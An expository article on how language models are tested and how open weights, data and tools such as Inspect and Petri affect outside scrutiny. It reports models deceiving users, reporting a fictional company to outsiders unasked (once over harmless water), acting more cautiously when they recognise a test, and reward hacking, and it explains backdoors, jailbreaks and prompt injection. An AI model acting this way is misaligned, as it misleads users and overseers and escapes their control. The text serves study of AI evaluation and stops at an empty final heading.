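# Open tools, shared red teaming and public test environments for language models

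## What testing a language model involves and what the dispute over openness is about

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate, summarise and answer questions. The companies that build these models test them before and after release, as do academics, civil-society groups, independent evaluators and members of the public. How thoroughly outsiders can test a model depends partly on whether others have published the model itself, software for testing it, or the methods and results of earlier tests. Researchers, companies and officials disagree about how much of this to publish. Some argue that openness makes models safer because more people can look for faults. Others reply that the same material is useful to people who want to do harm.

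### Weights, services and safeguards

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical structure made of layers of small calculating units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. The strengths of the connections between units are the model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set them. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal from its training text but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Developers then train it further on chosen examples and reward it for answers that human raters prefer.

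A finished language model answers using its weights, a very long list of numbers, rather than rules written by a programmer. Researchers still poorly understand how those numbers produce a particular answer. Engineers therefore mostly have to run a model to find out what it will do, whereas they can work out what a pocket calculator will do by reading its code.

Most users never handle the weights, which the provider keeps on its own computers. A user types a request, called a prompt, into a website or app, and the provider's computers run the model and return an answer. Programmers can also use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send prompts and collect answers. A tester with a few thousand questions would normally use the API.

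A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through such a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Openness varies within both categories, and some developers also publish their training data and code.

Users usually talk to more than a model. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as an interface or content filters. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

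The distinction matters for safeguards, the measures meant to stop a system from causing harm, because some are built into the model and others operate around it. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, partly by inventing attacks and training it to handle them, which changes its weights. Separate filters screen prompts before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. Many providers also watch for signs of misuse and close suspected users' accounts. None of these measures is reliable alone, so developers combine them, a practice known as defence-in-depth.

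Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its refusal training, which further training can undo, but no filter unless she installs one. When a closed model's service turns down a request, a tester often cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that tests of a model's defences should perhaps always include an undefended version for comparison, which only the developer can supply for a closed model.

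Two common terms for attacks on these defences are "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a system's safeguards and obtain content they are meant to block. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material the system will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, so that the system follows the attacker's wishes instead of the user's.

### Benchmarks, red teaming and audits

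"Testing" covers several activities that answer different questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A tester sends each question to the model, a program or a person marks the answers, and the marks add up to a score. Using the same questions makes it possible to compare models' scores, much as an examiner compares candidates' marks on a written driving test. But if the questions turn up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, its score rises without any gain in ability. A learner who passes the written driving test may also still drive badly on a wet road. Similarly, an AI system's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

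Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its flaws. A shopkeeper who asks a friend to try to walk out with unpaid goods is red teaming the shop. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to US military exercises in which some of a force's own members played the enemy, which at the time was the Soviet Union. Computer-security specialists borrowed the name for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them. In a typical exercise, the organisers tell the testers what the model should not do, and the testers try one approach after another to make it do that.

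Red teaming has no fixed list of questions, so the result depends heavily on who is testing, how long they have and what they think to try. According to CSET, red teaming can show that a weakness exists but not that none does. A failed attack proves very little, because a better tester might have succeeded.

Opinions differ on what counts as red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a working definition of structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's collaboration. That describes experts invited by a company better than outsiders who only have a user account. What gets tested also varies. *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how Microsoft's staff first tested the model GPT-4 without any of Microsoft's own safeguards, and later tested Bing Chat, the product built on it, with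 safeguards in place. They tested both because many risks depend on the application, and testing the model alone would have missed them.

An audit checks a developer's claims against evidence. A mechanic who compares a used car with the seller's description and the service records for a buyer is doing a small audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a demanding version for the most capable systems. Independent auditors would have deep and secure access to non-public information, which they would use to verify the developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They might run benchmarks or a red team, but they would also interview staff and read internal records, because a claim such as "we tested for this before release" is about the company's conduct and can't be verified by prompting the model.

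### The case for openness

In October 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University coordinated an open letter saying that for AI safety "openness is an antidote not a poison". More than 1,800 people signed it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later meeting in the same series and argues in more detail that published weights, tools that work together and public governance can improve safety, partly by enabling independent scrutiny. The argument about scrutiny has five premises.

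1. Developers' own testing leaves some flaws unfound or unreported.
2. People outside the developer find some of those flaws.
3. To find them, outsiders need tools, access and permission.
4. Openness supplies these without giving the tested company control of the results.
5. What outsiders find leads to fixes or to better decisions.

The first premise combines two complaints, that flaws go unfound and that they go unreported. Flaws go unfound because a company's testers look where they expect trouble. Gillespie and colleagues point out that these testers understand the technology but may have little training in the languages, law or history that would help them recognise a harm to people unlike themselves. Flaws can go unreported because a non-disclosure agreement may prevent a paid tester from speaking publicly. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely lets outsiders judge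 whether a developer softened or withheld an unwelcome result. Secrecy need not involve bad faith, and CSET grants that companies have understandable reasons to keep the details of their testing private, including the risk of showing attackers how they look for weaknesses.

The second premise is modest as worded, since it holds if outsiders find only some of the flaws that the developer missed or kept quiet. How plausible it is depends on the flaw. A nurse might notice within minutes that a chatbot gives unsafe dosage advice, which a team of engineers could miss. But she could not find a flaw that shows up only in the company's training records, however many colleagues helped her. Bengio and colleagues say more generally that releasing a model's weights lets more people study it, which makes finding flaws more likely but does not guarantee it.

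An outsider who wants to test a language model needs tools, access and permission, which are separate, and may be unable to proceed if any one is missing. Tools are the software that runs tests and keeps the records. Access ranges from a chat window to the model's weights. Permission may be the hardest to get, because a researcher who sends a closed model hundreds of harmful requests looks just like an attacker to the provider, whose monitoring can cut off both.

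The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Developers already give some outsiders special access, usually under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that this leaves developers with substantial influence over the work's timing, scope and publication. A researcher who tests a set of weights on her own machine doesn't have to negotiate with the developer, who cannot close her account or change the model halfway through her experiment. However, she can learn only indirectly about one company's closed model by studying the weights of another company's model, and having an open testing tool doesn't give her the right to use it on any system.

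Brundage and colleagues propose a rival answer to the same problem, in which independent auditors see the relevant details of a system in private and publish their conclusions. They argue that public transparency cannot by itself justify trust in the most capable systems, because many of those details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A reader can agree that companies should not be left to assess their own systems and still doubt that openness is the remedy.

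The fifth premise is easy to overlook. Finding a flaw does not fix it, and openness can make it harder to fix for every user. The provider of a closed model can correct it for everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. This difficulty matters less for the second half of the premise, about better decisions, because a hospital that learns of a flaw can choose a different model even if nobody fixes the first one.

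### The case against

The opposing argument starts from the same releases and has four premises.

1. The releases that help outside testers also help attackers.
2. They add to what attackers already have.
3. Nobody can recall a release.
4. The added harm exceeds the gain.

Few people on either side deny the first of these, at least for weights and for methods of attack. Anyone who reads a tester's prompt can learn the weakness it exposed. If researchers can retrain a model to study its refusals, other people can retrain it to remove them. Bengio and colleagues add a less obvious route, in which attackers study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities that similar closed models share.

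Supporters of openness usually dispute the second premise. They judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing models, tools and information. François and colleagues compare the dispute with an older one over publishing security tools that help both attackers and defenders. They cite the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which holds that in many cases attackers will get such tools anyway. If that is also true of a given AI release, withholding it mainly deprives the defenders. One of the main disagreements is whether what holds for a password-testing program also holds for the weights of a capable general-purpose model.

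Mistakes in releasing a model's weights are more serious because nobody can recall them. A hosting site can take the weights down, which will stop some casual users, but anyone who has already made a copy keeps it. A company that misjudges a closed model can still withdraw it or add a filter the next day. Opponents of a release can therefore argue for caution without claiming that harm is likely. They need only argue that developers cannot yet predict well what a model will enable, and that it is unwise to do something irreversible under that uncertainty.

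The last premise requires comparing the gain with the harm, and there is no agreed way to do this. The gain includes whatever outside testers find, as well as benefits unrelated to testing, such as adapting a model to a language that large companies neglect. The harm may be rare and severe, and may fall on people who never used the model. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one adds an acceptable amount, so judging each release separately may lead to a different conclusion from judging the whole series.

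Someone can accept every premise of the case for openness and still oppose a particular release because they think its harm would outweigh the real benefit of outside scrutiny. Both cases can also hold at once, for different releases. A program that sends questions to a model and adds up the marks is of very little use to an attacker, so the second premise against openness looks weak there, even if it is strong for the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon. A collection of successful jailbreaks falls somewhere in between, and its danger may fade as providers fix the flaws it exposes. A person can therefore consistently want the marking program published and those weights withheld, and might reasonably want the weights of a much weaker model published too.

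## What parts of a model can be open, and what outsiders can check with each

A developer can publish some parts of a language model and keep others private, and what outsiders can check depends on which parts they have. For example, outsiders with the model's weights can study how it produces an answer, but they need the training data to find out whether it included their test questions.

### Weights, data and pipeline

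*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) distinguishes three components: weights, data and pipeline. An open-weight model also has open data if its developer publishes the training material from every stage, including any text that another model generated. An open pipeline is everything else that someone needs to understand how the developer built the model. This includes at least documentation and the code for filtering the data, training the model and evaluating it. Some developers add logs of the training run and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

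A fully transparent model has all three components open. The examples below follow the classification by Zingg and colleagues, as of October 2026.

| Weights | Data | Pipeline | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Closed | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude |
| Open | Closed | Closed | DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4 |
| Open | Open | Closed | Jupiter-N-120B, from Locai Labs in the UK |
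| Open | Closed | Open | ALIA, from Spain |
| Open | Open | Open | Apertus 1.5, from Switzerland; OLMo, from the US research institute Ai2 |

They found no notable model with closed weights and either of the other components open.

Some models don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Zingg and colleagues count data as open if the developer publishes most of it, so Nvidia's Nemotron 3 qualifies as fully transparent even though Nvidia had no right to redistribute some of the training data. Locai Labs published all the data it used itself, but it started from a Nemotron model. Other developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the texts, and those pages can change or disappear. Zingg and colleagues accept such a list if someone could largely reconstruct the dataset from it.

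Developers often call models "open source" when they have published only the weights, and many researchers object. Source code is the readable text from which a programmer builds a program, and anyone who has it can change the program and rebuild it. Weights are more like the finished program. A user can run and adapt them but can't remake them without the data and the pipeline. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024, but Zingg and colleagues consider its data requirements too loose.

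Some practical reasons favour a looser standard. Developers may have no right to republish texts that they trained on, and a published dataset lets copyright holders search for their work and use what they find in court. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data. The label also has legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act reduces some obligations for models released under an open-source licence. A tester can avoid the argument over the label by asking which components she can get.

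### Which questions each level of access can answer

A developer can publish a component for everyone or give chosen evaluators private access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access includes the weights, the internal calculations and the ability to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access is a separate category that covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, and a developer can grant it with or without the weights. Anyone who downloads a fully transparent model has white-box access and all or most of the training data.

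| Question | Black-box | Partial | White-box | White-box with training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model give a bad answer? | Yes, if the tester finds one | Yes, with its probability | Yes, with a more powerful search | Yes, with clues about where to look |
| Why does it give that answer? | No | Rarely | Sometimes | More often |
| Did it see the test in training? | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the published data are complete |
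| Can a tester repeat the result after the provider changes the model? | Only if the provider keeps the old version | Only if the provider keeps the old version | Yes, if she has her own copy | Yes, if she has her own copy |

A black-box tester can show that a model gives a bad answer by getting it to produce one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) is much more sceptical of research on closed models, but accepts it for "existence proofs", which show that a system can do something at least once. Most red-teaming findings are existence proofs, so this is a large concession for safety testing.

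Finding the bad answers is harder, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A black-box tester has to guess which inputs to try, while a white-box tester can search much more efficiently by calculating how a small change to an input would affect the output. Casper and colleagues add that such searches find failures on gibberish-like text that a human tester would almost certainly never type. A white-box tester can also train the model a little further to see whether it still has a harmful ability that its refusals hide. Finding nothing with these methods is better evidence of safety than finding nothing with black-box tests, though it is still not proof.

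Partial access, such as access to a model's probabilities, helps outsiders check how sure the model is. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know how much to trust a model's first suggested diagnosis. She could ask the model for a percentage, but the number it writes need not match the probability it gave the diagnosis. Probabilities also let a tester examine answers that the model is unlikely to write. In one test of physical common sense, a camper who has forgotten her pillow stuffs an old sweater instead, and the tester checks whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the stuffing. Some closed services report probabilities for the words in an answer, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current one that reports them for words the tester chooses.

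Explaining why a model gave an answer usually requires white-box access. Casper and colleagues note that a model's own explanations tend not to match how it reached its answer, so asking it for its reasons is unreliable. Testers of a closed service also have trouble distinguishing what the model did from what the system around it did. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. For instance, a good arithmetic score could be due to a calculator that the provider added.

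Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With black-box access, she can ask the same questions as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers, but she might miss the question on which they differ. With white-box access, she can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal calculations. If the program fails, she has stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way, though she has to assume that a better program would also have failed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

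Training data can explain some of a model's behavior. If a developer relied on human raters from one narrow group, an auditor who knows this can look for that group's biases in the model. Michaelov and colleagues therefore say that open weights are only sometimes enough for research into a model's internal mechanisms.

Training data matter most for checking contamination, which means that a model was trained on the questions used to test it. A tester who has the data can search it for those questions. Researchers have also tried to infer from a model alone whether it was trained on a given text, but Zingg and colleagues report that these methods are generally weak on large general-purpose models and only slightly stronger with access to the weights.

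The last row of the table concerns what Michaelov and colleagues call the versioning problem. Providers of closed models update them, sometimes without notice, and retire old versions. Michaelov and colleagues cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that performance at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%. Both GPT-3.5 versions are now gone, so nobody can repeat that half of the study. A provider could solve most of the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping it available for years and giving credible assurances that it had not changed. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all three. A saved copy of an open-weight model stays the same, although differences in hardware and software can still slightly affect its output.

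Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are unsuitable for most research that evaluates models, compares them or explains their behaviour, and that reviewers may reject papers that ignore the problem. This seems right for general claims about language models, but it is less persuasive for someone choosing a product. A hospital comparing two closed chatbots needs to know which one makes fewer mistakes this month, even if the result soon goes out of date and nobody can say which component caused it. The researchers partly allow for this, saying that research on how AI affects people should generally use the systems that people use.

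White-box access does not always require publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe secure arrangements that let auditors run their own analyses through a special interface, or at the developer's premises, without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could explain a model's behaviour this way as well as they could with a public release, and the developer could also give them access to the training data. But outsiders would need the developer's agreement to repeat the work later.

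### The "many eyes" argument

A contamination check searches only the published data, so it will miss anything else the developer trained on. Supporters of full transparency often answer worries about dishonest developers with a principle from open-source software, that bugs are easy to find if enough people look for them. The programmer Eric Raymond popularised this principle in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*.

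The argument works in software because reviewers can read the source code and work out what a program will do. Users can then build the program from that code themselves and check that it matches the one they downloaded bit by bit, a practice known as reproducible builds. Developers risk exposure if they hide something malicious in the code or ship a program that doesn't match it, so users need to take little on trust.

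Even in software, open code does not guarantee that anyone reads it carefully. Zingg and colleagues point to flaws that sat in public code for years. They also cite a 2011 study by Guido Schryen that found no significant difference in the number or severity of vulnerabilities between open-source and closed-source programs.

Their main objection is that language models lack the features that made the argument plausible for software. A competent programmer can recognise a line of code that sends a user's password to a stranger, but nobody can spot the same intention in billions of weights. The training data are readable, but far too extensive for people or even automated tools to inspect in enough depth.

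This matters most for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write secure programs for everyone except users who mention a certain company. Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that a few poisoned documents can create a backdoor, and theoretical work showing someone can plant one that is provably undetectable even with white-box access. If an outsider found the poisoned documents, the developer could say it had collected them from the web by accident.

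Fully transparent models can depend on models that are not transparent. The developers of Apertus, for example, used other models' answers in the later stages of training. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained on another model's output can pick up some of its traits, so users may have to trust the other model's developer too.

Users also cannot confirm that the published weights came from the published data and pipeline. Few organisations could afford to retrain a large model, and one that did would almost certainly get different weights. Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of a fully transparent model still have to trust its developer to a significant degree.

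This objection is strong against the claim that transparency makes trust unnecessary, but much weaker against the claim that outsiders can find flaws, because most flaws are unintentional and testers can often find them by running the model. Zingg and colleagues also accept that transparency limits what a dishonest developer can do. For instance, a developer cannot secretly switch a user to a cheaper model if she runs her own copy. They doubt that transparency deters dishonesty when the chance of detection is low, but even a low chance might worry a developer with a reputation to lose.

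### Checking how a model was trained

Training produces different weights each time partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chips used for training split long sums among thousands of parallel units and combine the results in an order that depends on the hardware. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), small differences accumulate over a training run, so an auditor who repeats even an honest run may get different weights, and a mismatch does not prove that anything is wrong.

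Some engineers think people exaggerate this difficulty. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports the US Software Engineering Institute's view that the difficulty is a set of well-understood engineering problems. With the right settings, a developer can make training repeatable on one type of machine with one version of the software. But an exact match is generally not guaranteed on a different chip or with newer software, and an outside auditor may have neither the original equipment nor the money to use it for months. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a training run without repeating all of it.

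Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the developer keep a record of the run, including the order of the data and regular checkpoints. They had other uses in mind, such as settling who owns a stolen model, but the same record could show how a developer trained a public one. An auditor picks a checkpoint, repeats the next few training steps and gets her own set of weights, W′. She compares it with W, the set that the developer recorded at the same point, and accepts the steps if

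d(W, W′) < δ

where d measures the distance between the two sets and δ is the largest difference she is willing to attribute to rounding and similar noise. She can check a sample of steps instead of the whole run. The weakness is that δ has to be large enough to let honest runs pass, which leaves some room for dishonest ones. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that someone could fake a passing record for less than the cost of training, and concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

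Verifiable training is meant to remove the noise rather than tolerate it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh round intermediate results so that small differences disappear before they accumulate. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with about 1.6 billion weights, using their software that fixes the order of every calculation and of the data, so that different makes of chip produce identical results. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) for each of the roughly 81,000 steps. An auditor can repeat one step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly. One auditor could not feasibly repeat every step, so the plan is for many auditors to check different steps.

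By Gensyn's measurements, training this way cost about five times as much as training with standard optimised software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, and Open-1B scores lower on benchmarks. The checks also rely on a library of mathematical operations that Gensyn describes as proprietary, which is awkward in a system meant to reduce the need to trust the developer. Zingg and colleagues accept that the method works for small models but say it is not yet efficient enough for the most capable ones and requires a lot of computing from auditors.

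Attested training lets outsiders check how a model was trained without repeating any steps. The developer runs the training inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that outside software cannot alter. The chip measures the loaded code and signs the measurement with a key certified by the manufacturer. The training program adds hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced. A user can then compare this signed report with the published code, data and weights. She doesn't have to take the developer's word for the training, but she has to trust the manufacturer and assume nobody has broken the chip's protection. According to Zingg and colleagues, researchers have shown that attested training works only for small models and for further training of existing ones. They expect this to improve as chipmakers add the protection to the processors used for large training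 runs.

A developer could also provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without disclosing the data behind it. Zingg and colleagues say that producing one for a training run currently costs too much to be practical.

These methods can show that the developer used the published data and nothing else, which would expose a backdoor planted with secret data. They would not detect a backdoor hidden among the published documents, so even if they worked perfectly, they would not show that a model is safe.

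### What outsiders can do without proof of training

Much of the value of openness remains even if nobody can prove which model a developer trained on a published dataset, because people can still search the dataset for harmful or private material. Casper and colleagues cite audits by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets. Such searches can lead to changes. Zingg and colleagues mention a later version of LAION-5B, a large dataset for image models, with additional safety fixes.

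Contamination checks are also useful without proof that the published data matches the training data, although a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. If a tester finds a benchmark's questions in the published data, she has good reason to distrust the model's score, because a developer would have little reason to add them only to the published version. If she finds none, she still has to trust that the developer published all the training data. Users of a model with closed data cannot run this search.

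OLMo shows what a fully transparent release gives other researchers. Ai2 said in *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) that it had released the model's training data, code, logs and checkpoints so that others could build on the work without starting from scratch. Donaghy and colleagues did so when they adapted the published OLMo 2 recipe to train Open-1B. They followed its advice on keeping training stable, but the corrections to the weights still grew slowly during the run. They traced this to a fault in their own code and fixed it. They could also compare their finished model with one whose training budget they knew.

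Checkpoints and data let researchers study how a model acquires a behaviour, which they cannot do with the final weights alone. Michaelov and colleagues name OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM as the most open models for this work, and cite research that traces facts a model has learned back to documents in its training data. With Pythia, researchers can also compare several training runs that differ only in their random starting point. If a behaviour appears in one run and not the others, chance is a more likely explanation than the data.

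Open weights alone are enough for many studies of a model's internal workings. Casper and colleagues cite evidence from such studies that language models represent space and time internally. Zingg and colleagues, who have doubts about transparency, say that much of what researchers know about the vulnerabilities of language models came from open-weight models and was later applied to closed ones. The same knowledge can help attackers, and developers have no quick and reliable way to repair a model's weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States gives researchers without powerful computers free access to the internal calculations of widely used open-weight models.

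Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them as it can withdraw access to a closed model. A researcher who doubts a colleague's result on an open-weight model can therefore repeat the test years later, if one of them kept a copy of the weights and she has the hardware to run the model.

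## Open testing tools: how they work and who controls them

To repeat a colleague's test, a researcher needs the same model and the same questions, and she has to ask them in the same way and mark the answers by the same rule. An evaluation framework is software that asks the questions and marks the answers consistently, and keeps a record. Several widely used frameworks are open source, so an outsider can read, run and change the code without asking the company whose model she is testing.

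### One test question from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, develops one of these frameworks, *Inspect*, with the non-profit Meridian Labs. Inspect offers more than 200 ready-made tests. A tester can run them on a model on her own computer or through more than 20 providers, and switch models by changing a single option.

Each Inspect test has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the test items, usually questions paired with correct answers. The solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer marks it. Inspect then writes the results to a log.

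An introductory example in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* uses the Sally-Anne test of whether someone can recognise another person's false belief. In one item, Jackson and Chloe are in a hall and some boots are in the bathtub. Jackson leaves, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. The model has to say where the boots were at the beginning, and the stored answer is "bathtub". This item only checks that the model has followed the story, but in others the model has to say where a character will look for something.

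The solver in this example tells the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, and then has the model criticise that answer and try to improve it. A simpler solver would just send the question. A model might get a question right with one solver and wrong with the other, so two testers who use the same questions can get different scores.

If the model replies that the boots started in the bathtub, a scorer that searches for the word "bathtub" would accept the reply, but it would also accept "in the pantry, not the bathtub". The example therefore uses a judge model, a language model that marks model output, to compare the reply with the stored answer. By default, Inspect uses the model under test as the judge. This is convenient for a quick trial, but a tester publishing a comparison of several models should choose one judge for all of them.

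According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, the log records the task, the model, the solver's steps and the settings, as well as the input, output, correct answer and score for every item. If the tester later finds that the judge was wrong about the boots, she can correct the score with a function that keeps the old value and records who changed it and why. This helps honest testers track their corrections, but it is weaker protection against dishonest ones because the log is a file on the tester's own computer.

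The evaluation harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, runs models through standard academic benchmarks under a common setup. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Position* as a de facto industry standard. Microsoft's PyRIT helps red teamers automate their attacks, including conversations in which each new prompt depends on the model's last reply. NVIDIA's garak tries a library of known attacks on a model and lists the ones that work. Promptfoo is mainly for companies that want to test their own applications, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot, before customers use them.

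### How Petri works

A fixed list of questions is a poor way to find out how a model behaves in a long conversation, or when it can read files and send e-mails. To test this by hand, an engineer has to invent the files and e-mails, write software to present them and read what the model did. *Petri*, an open-source tool from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, uses language models to do most of this work. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect and released it in October 2025.

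A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hospital patient believes his doctor is poisoning him through his drip. The researcher might want to know whether a model would encourage this belief.

An auditor model reads the seed and plays the patient. It sends the first message to the model being tested (the target) and bases its next message on the reply. In other scenarios the target can use tools, for example to search a company's files, and the auditor makes up the search results. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

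The main advantage is speed. Anthropic's researchers once spent more than an afternoon building a test of how much models rely on their written reasoning, then rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. But they found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so a person still has to think of what to test.

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models from three companies took turns as auditor and judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 scorings for each target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates.

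Anthropic's model thus came out near the top of Anthropic's own test. Using other companies' models as judges gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic still chose the scenarios and wrote the judge's instructions, which it had tuned for one of its Claude models. Anthropic also warns that Petri is not primarily a benchmark. The scores depend on how many of the seeds could provoke a given behaviour, so the absolute scores mean little, though Anthropic considers comparisons between models generally informative. These comparisons can still mislead, because two of the open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, often failed to use the simulated tools correctly, and a model that can't operate a tool has little chance to misuse it.

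The trial is better evidence that Petri can find behaviour worth investigating. In some scenarios, the target model worked for a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing in its files. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, guessed at the causes and tested them with new versions of the scenarios. Models were more likely to report wrongdoing if they had been working autonomously and if the company's leaders were involved. Some even tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the files said the water was harmless. The researchers concluded that models were responding partly to the narrative pattern of the scenarios.

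### Models that recognise a test

If a model treats a scenario as a story, it may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It may also detect the test and act more cautiously, which would make it look safer than it is.

The first version of Petri gave models many clues that they were being tested. Some messages carried dates from 2024, which a model trained on later text could recognise as out of date. The auditor also wrote differently from real users. Anthropic compared the auditor's messages with a large collection of real conversations and found that the auditor used "curious" 233 times as often as real users and asked almost six times as many questions per message.

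Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, introduced two remedies. One was a realism classifier, another language model that checks what the auditor is about to send and returns it for a rewrite if it seems implausible. For the other, Anthropic's researchers revised the seeds by hand, adding names, places and background so that the auditor had less to make up, and making the temptations less obvious. They also wrote 70 new seeds, for a total of 181.

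Anthropic tested the remedies on ten models. Among the Claude models, the rate of test recognition fell by a median of 21.7% with the revised seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. These figures count only cases in which a model's reasoning expressed a belief that it was in a test. Anthropic expected unexpressed recognition to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

With the remedies in place, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, however, they found that some models had probably just missed the temptation, which now came later and among more mundane material. A test can't show whether a model would resist a temptation it doesn't notice. Some clues are also impossible to remove. To find out what a model does with unusual authority, a tester has to give it that authority, which may look suspicious.

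Version 3.0, from May 2026, tries to solve the problem by using real software. Its optional add-on Dish, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, runs the target inside one of three programming assistants: Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI. The target gets the assistant's real instructions and tools, although the auditor still makes up most of the tool results. Anthropic says that version 3.0 also separates the auditor's software from the target's, so that users can adapt each one, and connects Petri to Bloom, a tool for studying a single behaviour in more depth.

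Some evidence suggests that real materials make audits more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code from real deployments. They measured realism with a "win rate" that reflects how hard it is to tell an audit from real use. In audits of reward hacking, where a model games the check on its work instead of doing the task properly, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models cheated about as often as before. The artificial scenarios may not have distorted this behaviour much, or the improved ones may still have been too artificial to make a difference.

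Making individual messages more lifelike seems to help less. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose prompts were hard to distinguish from those of real users. Giving the auditor this generator did not make the audits more realistic, apparently because the generator did not help sustain a long conversation.

Because Petri is open, anyone can read its standard seeds, including the companies whose models it tests, and the seeds may end up in the training data of later models. A tester can reduce this risk by writing her own seeds and keeping them private, but then other people can't repeat her test.

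### Errors of the judge model

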